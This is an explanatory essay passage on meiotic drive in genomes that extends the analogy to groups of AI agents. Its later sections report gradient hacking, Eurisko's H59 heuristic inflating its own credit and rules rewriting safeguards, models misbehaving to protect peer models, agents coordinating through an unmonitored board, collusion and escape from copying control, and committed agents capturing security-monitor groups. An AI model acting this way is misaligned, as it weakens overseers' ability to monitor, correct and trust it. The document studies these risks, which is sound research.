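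Centromere drive would explain why centromere DNA changes unusually quickly, even though centromeres do the same job in almost all complex organisms. It would also explain the rapid change in some of the proteins that bind to centromeres and connect chromosomes to the spindle, including a special form of histone H3. The biologists Harmit Malik and Steven Henikoff proposed that centromeres repeatedly evolve variants that get into more eggs, and that these variants cause harm, for example by disrupting sperm production. Changes to the binding proteins would then spread if they made competing centromeres behave more equally. Such a change could weaken many driving centromeres at once, unlike a suppressor such as *Nmy*, which silences one family of genes.

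Most of this evidence is indirect. *Holding it together*, a study of fast-evolving meiosis proteins in fruit flies, describes centromere drive as a proposed explanation for their rapid evolution. Rapid change in a protein shows that selection favoured new versions, but not why. Haig cites findings that errors with human chromosome 16 at the mother's first meiotic division cause a third of the trisomies (embryos with an extra chromosome) detected at miscarriage. Unlike other trisomies, this one does not become dramatically more common with the mother's age. The DNA near the chromosome's centromere varies in size between people and shows signs of recent selection. Haig considers chromosome 16 a strong candidate for centromere drive, but none of these findings measures biased transmission.

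### R2d2 in laboratory mice

The R2d2 locus on mouse chromosome 2 provides much more direct evidence of female drive. In *A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion*, Didion and colleagues (2015) traced an inheritance bias in laboratory crosses to females that had one copy of the chromosome from the WSB/EiJ strain. That copy contains more than 30 consecutive repeats of a segment 127,000 DNA letters long. Classical laboratory strains, including the one used for the mouse reference genome, have no copies of the segment at that position.

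The team then found a mutation that had removed most of the copies without any apparent change to the surrounding DNA. Females with the shortened version passed it to half of their offspring, which shows that the extra copies cause the bias. *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*, a commentary on the work, reports that the number of copies fell from about 34 to 11 and that litters became larger. R2d2 therefore seems to reduce litter size.

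The bias also depends on genes elsewhere in the genome. Females with one high-copy chromosome pass it to between 50 and 95 per cent of their offspring, so some genetic backgrounds suppress the driver completely.

R2d2 has spread in the Diversity Outbred mice, a laboratory population descended from eight founder strains. Each founder's version of a locus should make up 12.5 per cent of the total, but *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21* reports that the WSB/EiJ version of the R2d2 region passed 60 per cent by generation 12. In the one-locus model, a harmless driver that reached 75 per cent of females' offspring and half of males' would rise that far in ten generations. The same version had levelled off at about 20 per cent in a related set of mouse lines that breeders were inbreeding. Inbreeding limits the spread of any driver.

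### Recombination as a defence

When suppressors work against only one driver, new ones have to evolve for the next driver. Some basic features of meiosis might instead make drive harder in general, whether or not they evolved for that reason.

Haig and Grafen argue that alleles increasing crossing-over spread by breaking up drive systems. They assume that new drivers keep arising. Their argument applies to killers made of two linked genes, which a crossover can turn into suicidal recombinants like those of Segregation Distorter (SD). Haig describes the outcome as a race between alleles that increase crossing-over and inversions that keep the two genes together.

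The main evidence that recombination evolved as a defense against drive is that several of the best-known sperm killers lie inside inversions, as you would expect if recombination destroys those that don't. This shows that recombination threatens these drivers, but not that drive is why organisms recombine. Other explanations are well supported, including that recombination brings useful mutations together and separates them from harmful ones. Crossovers also hold paired chromosomes together until the first meiotic division, and most species need at least one per pair for the chromosomes to separate properly.

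This defence also evolves slowly. Brandvain and Coop, in *Scrambling eggs*, simulated a driving centromere that works only with the help of a second gene on its chromosome and kills individuals with two copies. An allele that increased crossing-over between the two in females took about 11,400 generations to rise from 0.1 to 95 per cent. An allele that did so only in males took more than ten times as long. Selection this weak could shape recombination only if drivers were common over very long periods. Increased crossing-over also does nothing to stop single-gene drivers, such as the yeast *wtf* genes, or a centromere that needs no helper.

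### Why divide twice?

In meiosis, a cell copies every chromosome and then divides twice, which seems a roundabout way to halve the number of chromosomes. But if the cell split its two sets between two daughter cells without copying them first, a gene that killed the other daughter cell would always destroy its rival and never a copy of itself.

In two-step meiosis, a gene has no such reliable target. Haig calls cells that separate at the second division "sisters" and cells that separate at the first division "cousins", so each of the four cells has one sister and two cousins. At a locus with two different alleles, a cell's sister carries the same allele as the cell with probability 1 − F, and each cousin does with probability F/2. If F is 2/3, all three probabilities are one third, so a cell's position doesn't indicate whether it carries the rival allele. Near the centromere, where F is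 close to 0, a cousin almost always carries the rival allele, so a gene there could still gain by attacking cousins.

Haig had earlier implied that an allele was safest when F was one half, but in 2010 he corrected this to two thirds. He applied the same reasoning to the evolution of polar bodies. A gene that made a cell destroy the other three could spread if doing so more than doubled that cell's prospects, but the parent would benefit only if the survivor's prospects more than quadrupled. He considers such accounts of ancient events appealing but unlikely to be directly testable. An ordinary explanation for the two divisions is that meiosis evolved from normal cell division, which begins by copying the chromosomes. Two-step meiosis could make some killers less effective even if it did not evolve for that purpose.

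### Recombination rates that differ between the sexes

In many animals, females have more crossovers than males, and the excess is often concentrated near the centromeres, as in humans, mice, dogs and several fish. Some marsupials have higher rates in males. Brandvain and Coop argue that egg-biased drive could produce such differences between the sexes, because only crossovers in females affect this drive.

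Their predictions follow from the table of F values. Crossing-over between a driver and its centromere weakens a first-division driver and strengthens a second-division one. Unlinked alleles should therefore spread if they increase female crossing-over when the driver acts at the first division, or reduce it when the driver acts at the second. Alleles on the same chromosome as the driver and tightly linked to it should spread if they do the opposite. An allele that raises the female rate and lowers the male rate by the same amount can also spread, which a theory of sex differences needs to show.

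The theory could explain the high female crossover rate near centromeres in two ways. Unlinked genes may have raised the rate to weaken first-division drivers, or genes linked to second-division drivers may have raised it to strengthen those drivers. We can't distinguish these explanations from crossover rates alone.

In Haig's models, however, unlinked alleles spread when they make drive more effective. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about harm. Haig assumes that it depends on which alleles end up in neighbouring cells after meiosis, and in his stable cases a parent with one driver does better when the driver has a rival to exploit. Brandvain and Coop assume that harm depends on an individual's own genotype, so reducing drive puts fewer copies of the driver into the next generation. In R2d2 females, loss of the bias was associated with larger litters, which suggests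 selection against drive, though this is only one case. Haig also warns that someone free to choose where the drivers are and how they behave could explain any pattern of crossovers.

Several rival explanations don't involve drive at all. *A high-density linkage map reveals broad- and fine-scale sex differences in recombination* (2024), a study of the hihi, a New Zealand bird, sets out a number of them:

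- In species with X and Y chromosomes, selection against recombination between the two may reduce crossing-over across the whole male genome. This can explain species in which males have no crossovers at all, but not differences between regions of a chromosome.
- Eggs may wait years to complete meiosis, and extra crossovers may keep their chromosomes paired. Women with higher recombination rates do have more children, but the theory does not explain species that make eggs throughout life.
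- Selection may act more strongly on sperm or pollen than on eggs, favouring less recombination in males because it breaks up successful gene combinations. This is plausible in plants, but few genes are active in animal sperm.
- A crossover tends to prevent others nearby, and the distance over which it does so may be shorter in females.

Brandvain and Coop accept that no single theory is likely to explain everything. They suggest testing whether female recombination evolves fastest near centromeres, and there is some evidence for this in *Drosophila*. The pattern near centromeres needs explaining because crossovers very close to a centromere are thought to do little to hold chromosomes together and can cause them to separate incorrectly.

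### Fair meiosis as a veil of ignorance

Several biologists have compared the effect of fair meiosis to that of the "veil of ignorance" described by the philosopher John Rawls, behind which people choose what kind of society they want without knowing which member of it they will become. Mark Ridley developed the comparison in *Mendel's Demon* (2000), emphasising recombination. A gene that is constantly reshuffled has no lasting partners to cheat with, so it spreads mainly by helping to make a good organism.

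In *Social justice, genomic justice, and the veil of ignorance*, Okasha (2012) argues that the better parallel is between the economist John Harsanyi's theory and a different part of meiosis, in which an allele has an even chance of entering each gamete. Okasha compares the allele to Harsanyi's imagined observer, who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. Harsanyi concluded that this observer would choose whatever gave people the highest average well-being.

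In one of Okasha's examples, a driver reaches six of its carrier's nine gametes, while an ordinary allele reaches five of the ten that a healthy organism produces. If meiosis were fair, the driver would reach only 4.5 of the nine, so selection would oppose it. Okasha uses an allele's "preference" to mean only what natural selection would favour.

Suppose an organism leaves N gametes, x carrying allele A and the rest carrying allele a. An observer with an equal chance of being either allele values this outcome at half of x plus half of N − x, which is N/2. Under fair meiosis, each allele's expected number of copies is also N/2. Outcomes therefore rank by the organism's total number of gametes, both for the observer and for each allele.

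Critics of Harsanyi, including Amartya Sen, objected that he had not justified comparing one person's well-being with another's, or valuing a gamble by its average result. Okasha points out that neither objection applies to alleles. Biologists can compare alleles by counting copies, and selection favours the highest expected number of copies when the population is large and each organism's luck is independent.

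Okasha also asks why each meiosis is a separate coin toss, a question he cannot answer. A parent that tossed a single coin and put the same allele into all of its gametes would give each allele an equal chance too. Perhaps separate tosses are easier, because each egg or group of sperm comes from its own cell, and a single toss would have to be coordinated across all of those cells.

The veil may not need randomness. Some evening primroses put one set of chromosomes into all their pollen and the other into all their eggs. When one of these plants fertilises itself, every offspring inherits both sets, so the two sets have equal shares without any uncertainty.

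Okasha thinks Ridley confused the reason fairness is useful with one of the mechanisms that protect it. Recombination makes it uncertain which other genes a gene will travel with, whereas the observer behind the veil is uncertain only about his own identity. I find this persuasive as a point about the analogy, but it matters less for biology, because a gene that reliably travels with the same neighbours can sometimes bring the unfairness back. The veil also doesn't explain how fairness arises. Okasha's explanation is that unlinked genes will restore it because there are so many of them, but Veller's results show that their number is not enough when suppressors reduce their carriers' fitness or drive is weak.

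### Testing Mendel's first law in human sperm

*Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* notes that no one has definitively identified a segregation distorter in people. Distorters are hard to detect in families because each family has few children and errors in reading DNA can look like bias. A man's sperm allow a much stronger test because there are so many of them.

Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, analysed published DNA sequences from 41,189 sperm from 25 men, with between 969 and 3,377 from each. The sequencing had read only about 1 per cent of each sperm's genome. But sperm from the same man carry long stretches of the same two sets of chromosomes, so the team could reconstruct both sets and fill in the gaps. They then checked whether each of a man's two alleles had reached half of his sperm.

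Some large deviations will occur by chance among so many positions, so the team set a strict threshold. The table gives the probability that a real bias of a given size in one man would pass this threshold.

| Sperm from one man | Sperm with the favoured allele | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,711 (the average) | 57% | 68% |
| 1,711 | 58% | 91% |
| 950 | 59% | 64% |
| 950 | 60% | 84% |

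No position passed. The strongest signal, near the end of chromosome 2 in one man, was 56.2 per cent. Carioscia and colleagues also looked for many small biases spread across the genome. If an allele reaches a fraction k of a man's sperm, two of his sperm carry the same allele with probability k² + (1 − k)², which is lowest when k is one half. Sperm from the same man shared alleles 49.9996 per cent of the time, as expected under fair meiosis. An earlier study of families found that siblings shared alleles 50.43 per cent of the time, slightly more than expected. Selection after fertilisation could explain the excess among siblings, so both results can be right.

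The sperm test rules out strong, common drivers of some kinds, but it would miss many others. The driver in Veller's main example would reach 52.5 per cent of gametes. By my estimate, detecting a bias that small at one position would take about 15,000 sperm from one man. The test would also miss a driver like the mouse t-haplotype, however strong, because it leaves equal numbers of both kinds of sperm and affects only how well they swim. The test covers neither female meiosis nor the sex chromosomes, and the team had to exclude highly repetitive DNA, including centromeres. A sample of 25 men will also lack most rare alleles.

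The results also bear on Graham Bell's suggestion that genomes are full of distorters that cancel out. Cancellation by chance would be imperfect. If ten distorters lay close together on a pair of chromosomes, each shifting the ratio by one percentage point towards a randomly chosen side, the typical remaining bias would be about three points. If this were true throughout the genome, sperm from the same man would share alleles about 50.2 per cent of the time, but the measured figure is much closer to one half.

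Distorters would also have to cancel the effects of others nearby, because crossovers separate distant parts of a chromosome. For distorters that act before sperm are complete, Bell's idea therefore requires either very weak effects or a much closer balance than chance would produce. Distorters that act in eggs, or on sperm after they form, could still be common.

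## What a majority of AI agents would need in order to work like a genome

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Developers often run them in groups. Suppose most agents in a group pursue the goals their developers intended, while a few try to get themselves copied more often or to gain influence over the rest. If Leigh's argument applies to agents, the majority might restrain those few, as a genome often suppresses a driver. The evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore has compared meiotic drive with AI, but she looked for the driver inside a single model.

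### Self-promoting parts of one program

Elmore's comparison, which she drafted in 2022 and published later, starts from gradient descent, the standard way to train a model. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, by small amounts in the direction that most reduces its errors. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which a model, or part of one, influences its own training so that training does not change it.

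Elmore distinguishes two forms. In one, the whole model has acquired goals and adjusts its performance to protect them, which she compares to cancer. In the other, some circuits inside the model persist because training fails to rewrite them, and she compares these to meiotic drivers. She expects such circuits in parts of the model that training does not reach, or where changes would increase the model's errors. She presents all of this as speculation.

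She also points out that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination. One suggested candidate is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout would make it harder for a resistant circuit to rely on fixed partners, but it might also favour circuits with built-in spares. The comparison therefore has a possible driver but no obvious source of suppressors.

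Eurisko, an early AI program, contained a self-promoting part. Douglas Lenat built the program at Stanford to discover new ideas in fields such as set theory, war games and chip design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. According to the science writer George Johnson, each concept had a "Worth" score of up to 1,000 and a slot that recorded its creator.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes H59, a heuristic that the program wrote early on and that soon reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In a retelling on the forum LessWrong, the heuristic instead named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which caused the program to use it more often. In his passage on H59, Lenat mentions conjectures and a high score, but not more frequent use.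 Calling H59 a driver assumes that the credit it gained led to influence.

The other heuristics did not stop H59, although Eurisko did remove some bad rules. When it loosened heuristic H12 by changing an "and" to an "or", its records showed no benefit, so it deleted the new version and wrote rules against such changes. H59 probably escaped this check because it inflated the score the check relied on. H59 also added its name beside those of the other discoverers, so the other rules may have lost nothing.

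Any rule could alter any safeguard, so the programmers finally set aside a small amount of code that the program could not modify. The program's own remedies could also fail. One heuristic called for deleting every heuristic that the program had written, and it was among the first deleted. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code has resurfaced since Lenat's death and that an enthusiast has run it, so someone may yet be able to reproduce H59.

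### Six conditions

The genetic models and field cases suggest that a genome's majority contains a driver when six conditions hold:

- Most genes gain nothing from the bias, because they are not linked to the driver.
- Those genes bear the cost, because they share a body with the driver.
- Suppressors can arise at many loci, and one success is enough.
- A suppressor does less harm to its carrier than the driver does.
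- The driver and its suppressors reach the next generation through the same meiosis.
- A suppressor appears before the driver has done irreversible damage.

Extending this list to AI agents is an inference, although writers on AI have made parts of the argument independently.

### Who gains and who pays

A thousand agents that run on one model have identical weights, so if one of them persuades its operator to run more copies of that model, all thousand benefit equally. In genetic terms they are completely linked, so there is no unlinked majority. Their interests diverge only if a cheating agent promotes something that the others do not share, such as its own budget, instructions or stored notes.

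A group of agents built on different models is closer to a genome, because an agent gains no copies when a rival built on another model spreads, and it may lose work to that rival. But the agent still might not oppose the rival. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model in its tests misbehaved to protect another model.

The cheating also has to harm the majority in a way that makes it worthwhile for an individual agent to act against it. Suppose 100 agents share a reward of 1,000 points equally. One agent's self-promotion reduces the total by 50 points, or half a point each, and any agent that reports it loses one point. A report would gain the group 49 points but leave the reporter half a point worse off. In Scott and West's models, a suppressor gene avoids this problem because it protects the body that carries it, so its own copies benefit.

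*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that responsibility for a bad outcome is spread over many contributors, so no single agent's conduct is decisive, and that monitoring agents are often subject to the same selection as those they monitor. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares such situations to overfishing, where each fisher does best by continuing to fish even though they all want the stock to survive.

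Developers can get around this in two ways that a genome cannot. They can train agents to oppose cheating even when doing so disadvantages them, although later training that rewards only output could erode that disposition. A suppressor gene, by contrast, will disappear if it reduces its carriers' reproduction on balance. Developers can also select whole groups of agents instead of individuals. Elmore mentions a breeding experiment in which selecting chickens by group gave better total yields than selecting the most productive individuals, because the birds were less aggressive.

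### A thousand copies and one blind spot

The number of loci matters because a suppressor can arise separately at each one. Adding agents gives a similar benefit only if they fail in different ways.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far language models do. In a prediction market, participants bet on answers and the price serves as the group's estimate. The team had ten agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, trade on two-choice questions. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means that one agent's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 means that they err on the same questions. If N agents have an error correlation of ρ, they are worth

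N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The table applies this formula to groups of different sizes.

| Error correlation | 10 agents | 40 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 (about the level between different models) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 (about the level within one model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Markets of 5 to 40 agents were no more accurate than one agent working alone. Begin and colleagues calculated the figure for 1,000 agents from the formula and did not run a market of that size. They also found that preference optimization, a training step that steers models towards preferred answers, raised the correlation, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of models. If this holds for larger models, a method developers use to align agents also makes them more likely to fail together.

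The formula describes how well a group's average performs, but a genome needs only one suppressor to contain a cheat. A better measure of containment is the chance that at least one agent notices the cheat. Suppose a given trick has a 30 per cent chance of falling in a model's blind spot. Every copy of the model shares that blind spot, so adding copies cannot raise the chance of detection above 70 per cent. Three such models with independent blind spots could reach 97 per cent.

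Copies of one model are not exactly one locus, because agents with the same weights can still behave differently. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. Their experiment did not address whether roles also remove blind spots.

A mixed group may be less varied than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Begin and colleagues. Each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every model, so an unexpected event pushes all the errors in one direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that models can agree more than chance predicts because some questions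 are harder, and that estimates of excess agreement change drastically with the baseline. None of these studies measured whether models miss the same kinds of cheating, which is the correlation that matters here.

### What containment costs

Suppose each agent spends 5 per cent of its time checking the others. If cheating affects one task in 100 and destroys half the value of that task, the group loses 0.5 per cent of its output. Checking therefore uses up ten times as much output as it saves, so an operator who rewards output would favour groups that skip it. Scott and West's suppressor is less wasteful because it reduces fitness only when the distorter is present. The average loss is a poor guide, though, if a rare cheat could do catastrophic harm.

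Copies of one model have an advantage because a developer who finds a good check can give it to every copy with almost no extra effort, while a mixed group may need a different check for each model. In either kind of group, checking can take more resources over time. *Norms at a Price* argues that capable agents model one another, so monitors and the agents they monitor keep adapting to each other. Drivers and suppressors also evolve in response to each other, but through chance mutations and without foresight.

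### Agents that leave the shared process

A driver on a chromosome cannot reproduce without the rest of the genome. Each copy must pass through meiosis, where a suppressor in the same body can act on it. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a developer's or operator's control over which systems to copy, retrain or shut down.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich centre their reply on human control of AI systems' reproduction. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that criterion AI systems are still domesticated, and selection can favour docility in them as it has in many dogs. A system that copied itself without supervision, like a computer virus, would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems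 would be dangerous.

They add that self-copying systems would evolve by natural selection only if the copies varied, and that intelligent systems might plan their own changes instead. They also say that control over reproduction does not guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats the premise that Darwinian selection works as well in computers as in living things.

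If the agents are copies of one model whose weights a single company keeps secure, they share one copying process. One stolen or escaped copy is enough to break that arrangement, because it can multiply where no agent in the original group can act on it. A group that mixes models from different companies has several copying processes from the start, and a company that withdraws its own model cannot control the others. Agents can also escape oversight without copying themselves, as in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through an unmonitored message board during the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

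### Time for a remedy

Scott and West's example allows about 100,000 generations for a suppressor to appear, while a strong driver can spread through a population in ten. Genomes survive this delay because most drivers do limited damage. A group of agents might not survive a similar delay. A self-promoting agent that spread like Hamilton's driving Y, but with a new generation every hour, would go from one in 1,000 to half the group in ten hours.

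Remedies can also arrive much faster than mutations. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers understand their systems well enough to make large, directed changes, and that developers copy improvements from one another. A developer could retrain one model and replace every copy at once. In a mixed group, each developer would have to retrain and replace its own model, but a trick that worked against one model might fail against the others.

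Speeding up both the cheats and the remedies makes less difference than it seems. In Scott and West's formula, the average distortion depends on how long a remedy takes relative to the interval between new cheats. If a new cheat appeared every 30 days and each took three days to stop, the group would be compromised 10 per cent of the time. The result would be about the same if cheats came every three days and remedies took seven hours.

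That calculation assumes that a remedy still works when it arrives. A genetic distorter cannot prevent the mutation that will silence it, but an AI agent with enough access could disable the safeguards first. Lenat faced a simple version of this problem with Eurisko, whose rules could rewrite any protection he placed within their reach.

### Whose interests a majority enforces

Hendrycks proposes an institution that resembles a parliament of genes. AI systems would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one system from seizing control. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Hendrycks thinks it would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, so a numerical majority is not enough. He thinks power often concentrates in this way. He also warns that helping AI systems to cooperate would be catastrophic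 if they then colluded against humans.

The genetic argument does not protect against such collusion. By Scott and West's definition, a genome's majority cannot act against the individual's interest, but alignment is judged by an external standard, what people intended. If most agents in a group had the same unintended goal, the six conditions would help them suppress the few that still pursued the intended one. There is some evidence for this risk. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups that stayed in misaligned states, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that smaller models gave up a wrong answer only once it was outnumbered.

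Selection within a dog's genome favours silencing a driver that lowers the dog's fertility, but it does not favour silencing genes that make the dog bite its owner unless biting also reduces the dog's reproduction. Many dogs are gentle because breeders, acting from outside the genome, chose which dogs would have puppies.

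## Experiments with a minority inside groups of language-model agents

Genes never have to reach a decision together, but groups of AI agents often have to agree on one answer or plan. A few bad members can then pull the group towards the outcome they want or prevent it from agreeing. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed.

### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

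In the early 1980s Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out when honest computers can be sure of agreeing even if others are faulty. If B of N computers are faulty, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists only if N is at least 3B + 1. A group of four agents can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and a group of ten can tolerate three.

A group of three agents is too small to tolerate one that gives false reports. Suppose X reports a reading to Y and Z, who then tell each other what they heard. Y hears "high" from X, but Z claims that X said "low". Either X gave two different reports or Z is misquoting X, and Y cannot tell which. With a fourth agent, Y has another account of what X reported and can follow the majority. A group of 3B agents cannot tolerate B unreliable ones for the same reason, because it can divide into three blocs of B that act as X, Y and Z.

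According to Anand and Pappas (2026) in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, the theorem assumes that every agent can send messages to every other, that messages arrive on time, and that recipients know who sent them. Faulty agents may do anything, including telling different agents different things. If some pairs of agents cannot communicate directly, the network must also stay connected after the loss of any 2B members.

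The theorem establishes that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that a given group will follow one or that the answer it agrees on will be right. It counts faults regardless of their cause, so if a flaw in one model affects all of its copies, each copy counts as a separate faulty agent. Genomes have no such threshold, since one suppressor is enough to stop a driving gene.

### Agents that cannot settle on a number

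Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of language-model agents on a task with nothing at stake. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number, gave a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds, all the honest agents held the same number, and that number was one of their starting values.

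Only 41.6 per cent of runs without any faulty agent succeeded. The rate was 67.4 per cent for agents built on the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although there were none in either case.

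Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four malicious agents beside eight honest ones. A single malicious agent was enough to make the success rate collapse, although the theorem allows for three in a group of 11. Nearly all the failures were timeouts rather than invalid results. But the malicious agents were instructed to prevent agreement and had no number of their own to promote, so the result provides little evidence about whether a minority with a preferred outcome could steer a group.

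Anand and Pappas found a similar gap between theory and behaviour with 15 honest agents built on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The theorem allows for up to seven hostile agents in such a group. In ten runs per case, the groups agreed 70 per cent of the time with no hostile agents, 10 per cent with two and 30 per cent with four. The higher rate with four than with two suggests how noisy ten runs are. Extra rounds did not help when there were many hostile agents.

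Anand and Pappas then added a filter that drops the B lowest and B highest proposals before an agent sees the rest. Suppose B is 2, five honest agents propose 20, 22, 24, 25 and 27, and two hostile agents propose 1 and 49. The filter leaves 22, 24 and 25. Whatever the two hostile agents propose, every remaining number lies within the honest range. A number above that range could remain only if two others were higher, which would take three hostile agents.

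With the filter, the groups agreed in almost every run, even with more hostile agents than the theorem allows for. Anand and Pappas attribute this to weak opponents, since the hostile agents pushed towards the ends of the scale and did not know about the filter. Hostile agents that proposed numbers inside the honest range might have evaded it. The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of hostile agents, as a filter set for six hostile agents worked in every run with none, two or four. On a network where only some agents could communicate directly, the filter added little for groups within the theoretical limit, which did well without it.

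The filter treats every member alike, without identifying anyone as hostile, and leaves little to gain from an extreme proposal. In this respect it resembles fair meiosis more than a suppressor. It depends on ranking the proposals, which is easy for numbers and much harder for plans.

### Twelve agents and a committed group

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave the bad agents an outcome to promote. Twelve agents built on Llama 3.1 8B acted as security monitors that could either escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. In each round, the program drew 12 random pairs. Paired agents chose without seeing each other's choice, and each agent remembered the results of its last five encounters. Under the instructions, an agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 for differing, so the pressure to conform came from the rules of the game.

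All the agents were honest for the first 15 rounds. The experimenters then replaced some of them with committed agents, which always dismissed the alert, had the title of senior expert and gave a fixed justification. The table shows how likely the remaining honest agents were to dismiss the alert.

| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
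| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |

The rows for zero and six come from a separate set of runs, in which four committed agents gave 63.3 per cent, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little. Even with six committed agents, which is half the group rather than a minority, the honest agents' probability of dismissal rose by only 16 points. A single agent judging the same alert alone dismissed it about a third of the time. The honest agents had therefore shifted each other's judgement roughly as far in the peaceful rounds as the six committed agents shifted it later.

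Magistrali and Shani made the forecasts from peaceful rounds alone. They first measured how likely an honest agent was to dismiss the alert when its memory held zero, one, two and up to five dismissals by partners. Let m be the honest agents' average probability of dismissing, and let k of the N agents be committed. A randomly chosen partner then dismisses with probability

φ = (k + (N − k)m) / N

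This gives the chance of each possible memory, and combining these chances with the measured responses gives a new average probability of dismissing. The forecast is the value of m for which this new average equals m.

With six committed agents in the group, an honest agent remembered about 4.3 dismissals out of five, compared with 2.6 in a peaceful group. Each extra dismissal in memory thus raised the agent's probability of dismissing by about ten percentage points.

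Magistrali and Shani fixed their three forecasts, for two, four and five committed agents, before running those tests, and the forecasts missed by an average of 0.6 points. They counted an error of no more than five points as a success. A constant guess of 65 per cent would also have met that criterion, although its average error was 2.9 points. The method stayed within five points for groups of up to 48 agents, but its forecasts for those groups were consistently too high.

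Magistrali and Shani designed the evidence for this alert to be borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong. In a second test, which had a correct answer, a written rule forbade the agents to dismiss any alert with a missing audit record. A single agent broke the rule less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Honest agents in a peaceful group broke it about 1.1 per cent of the time, and the rate stayed the same when six committed agents dismissed the alert without comment. It rose to 4.9 per cent when the committed agents also argued for dismissal. The clear rule protected the group far better than the agents' judgement did in the borderline case.

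Magistrali and Shani also let honest agents read each other's reasons. With three committed agents and one version of the alert, this cancelled the committed agents' 21-point effect. With another version and six committed agents, groups that shared reasons reacted less to the pressure but dismissed the alert more often to begin with. As a result, they reached capture an average of 39 rounds sooner than groups that saw random words instead. Magistrali and Shani define capture as three quarters of honest agents dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row.

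Once the committed agents were gone, the honest agents' average returned close to its earlier level, whether the pressure had lasted 5 rounds or 30. Recovery was less steady when the experimenters removed the six committed agents without replacing them. All four of those groups left the captured state but later returned to it for a time.

### Does a minority steer a group or obstruct it?

Other experiments suggest that a minority can change a group permanently. Magistrali and Shani cite Ashery and colleagues (2025), who found that committed minorities overturned conventions that groups of language-model agents had formed. They also cite *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, by De Marzo and colleagues, which predicts the critical share of committed agents and whether a group recovers after those agents leave.

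Whether a critical share exists depends on how strongly agents respond to one another. In Magistrali and Shani's model, a group can have two self-sustaining states only if one extra dismissal in an agent's memory can raise its probability of dismissing by at least 20 percentage points (100 divided by the five memory slots). The largest increase they measured was 18 points, so their groups had only one self-sustaining state, which the committed agents shifted while they were present.

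The steepest step is only slightly below 20 points, and its uncertainty range extends just past 20. Recalculating the curve for agents that choose less randomly puts that step just above 20, although no one has run that experiment. A slightly more conformist model might therefore have a critical share.

The task probably matters for the same reason. A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, has no correct answer apart from what others do, so agents have little reason to resist when their partners change their behaviour. The security alert, by contrast, came with facts that favoured one reading or the other.

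*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found that stubborn agents mainly prevented agreement. Dhayalkar measured how eight models, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, revised their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view, then used the resulting rules to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. In these simulations, up to 10 per cent of the agents stayed at 95 per cent confidence in the claim. These stubborn agents moved the group's average confidence by no more than 15 points, but the share of simulations that ended in agreement fell from 100 to 0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.4 to 70.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

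Some of that fall may come from how the study defines agreement, which is a standard deviation in confidence below 12 points. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, they can push the standard deviation above that threshold by themselves. For example, if 10 per cent of the group is at 95 per cent confidence and everyone else is at exactly 40 per cent, the standard deviation is 16.5 points. The study would count this as disagreement even though the stubborn agents haven't swayed or divided anyone else.

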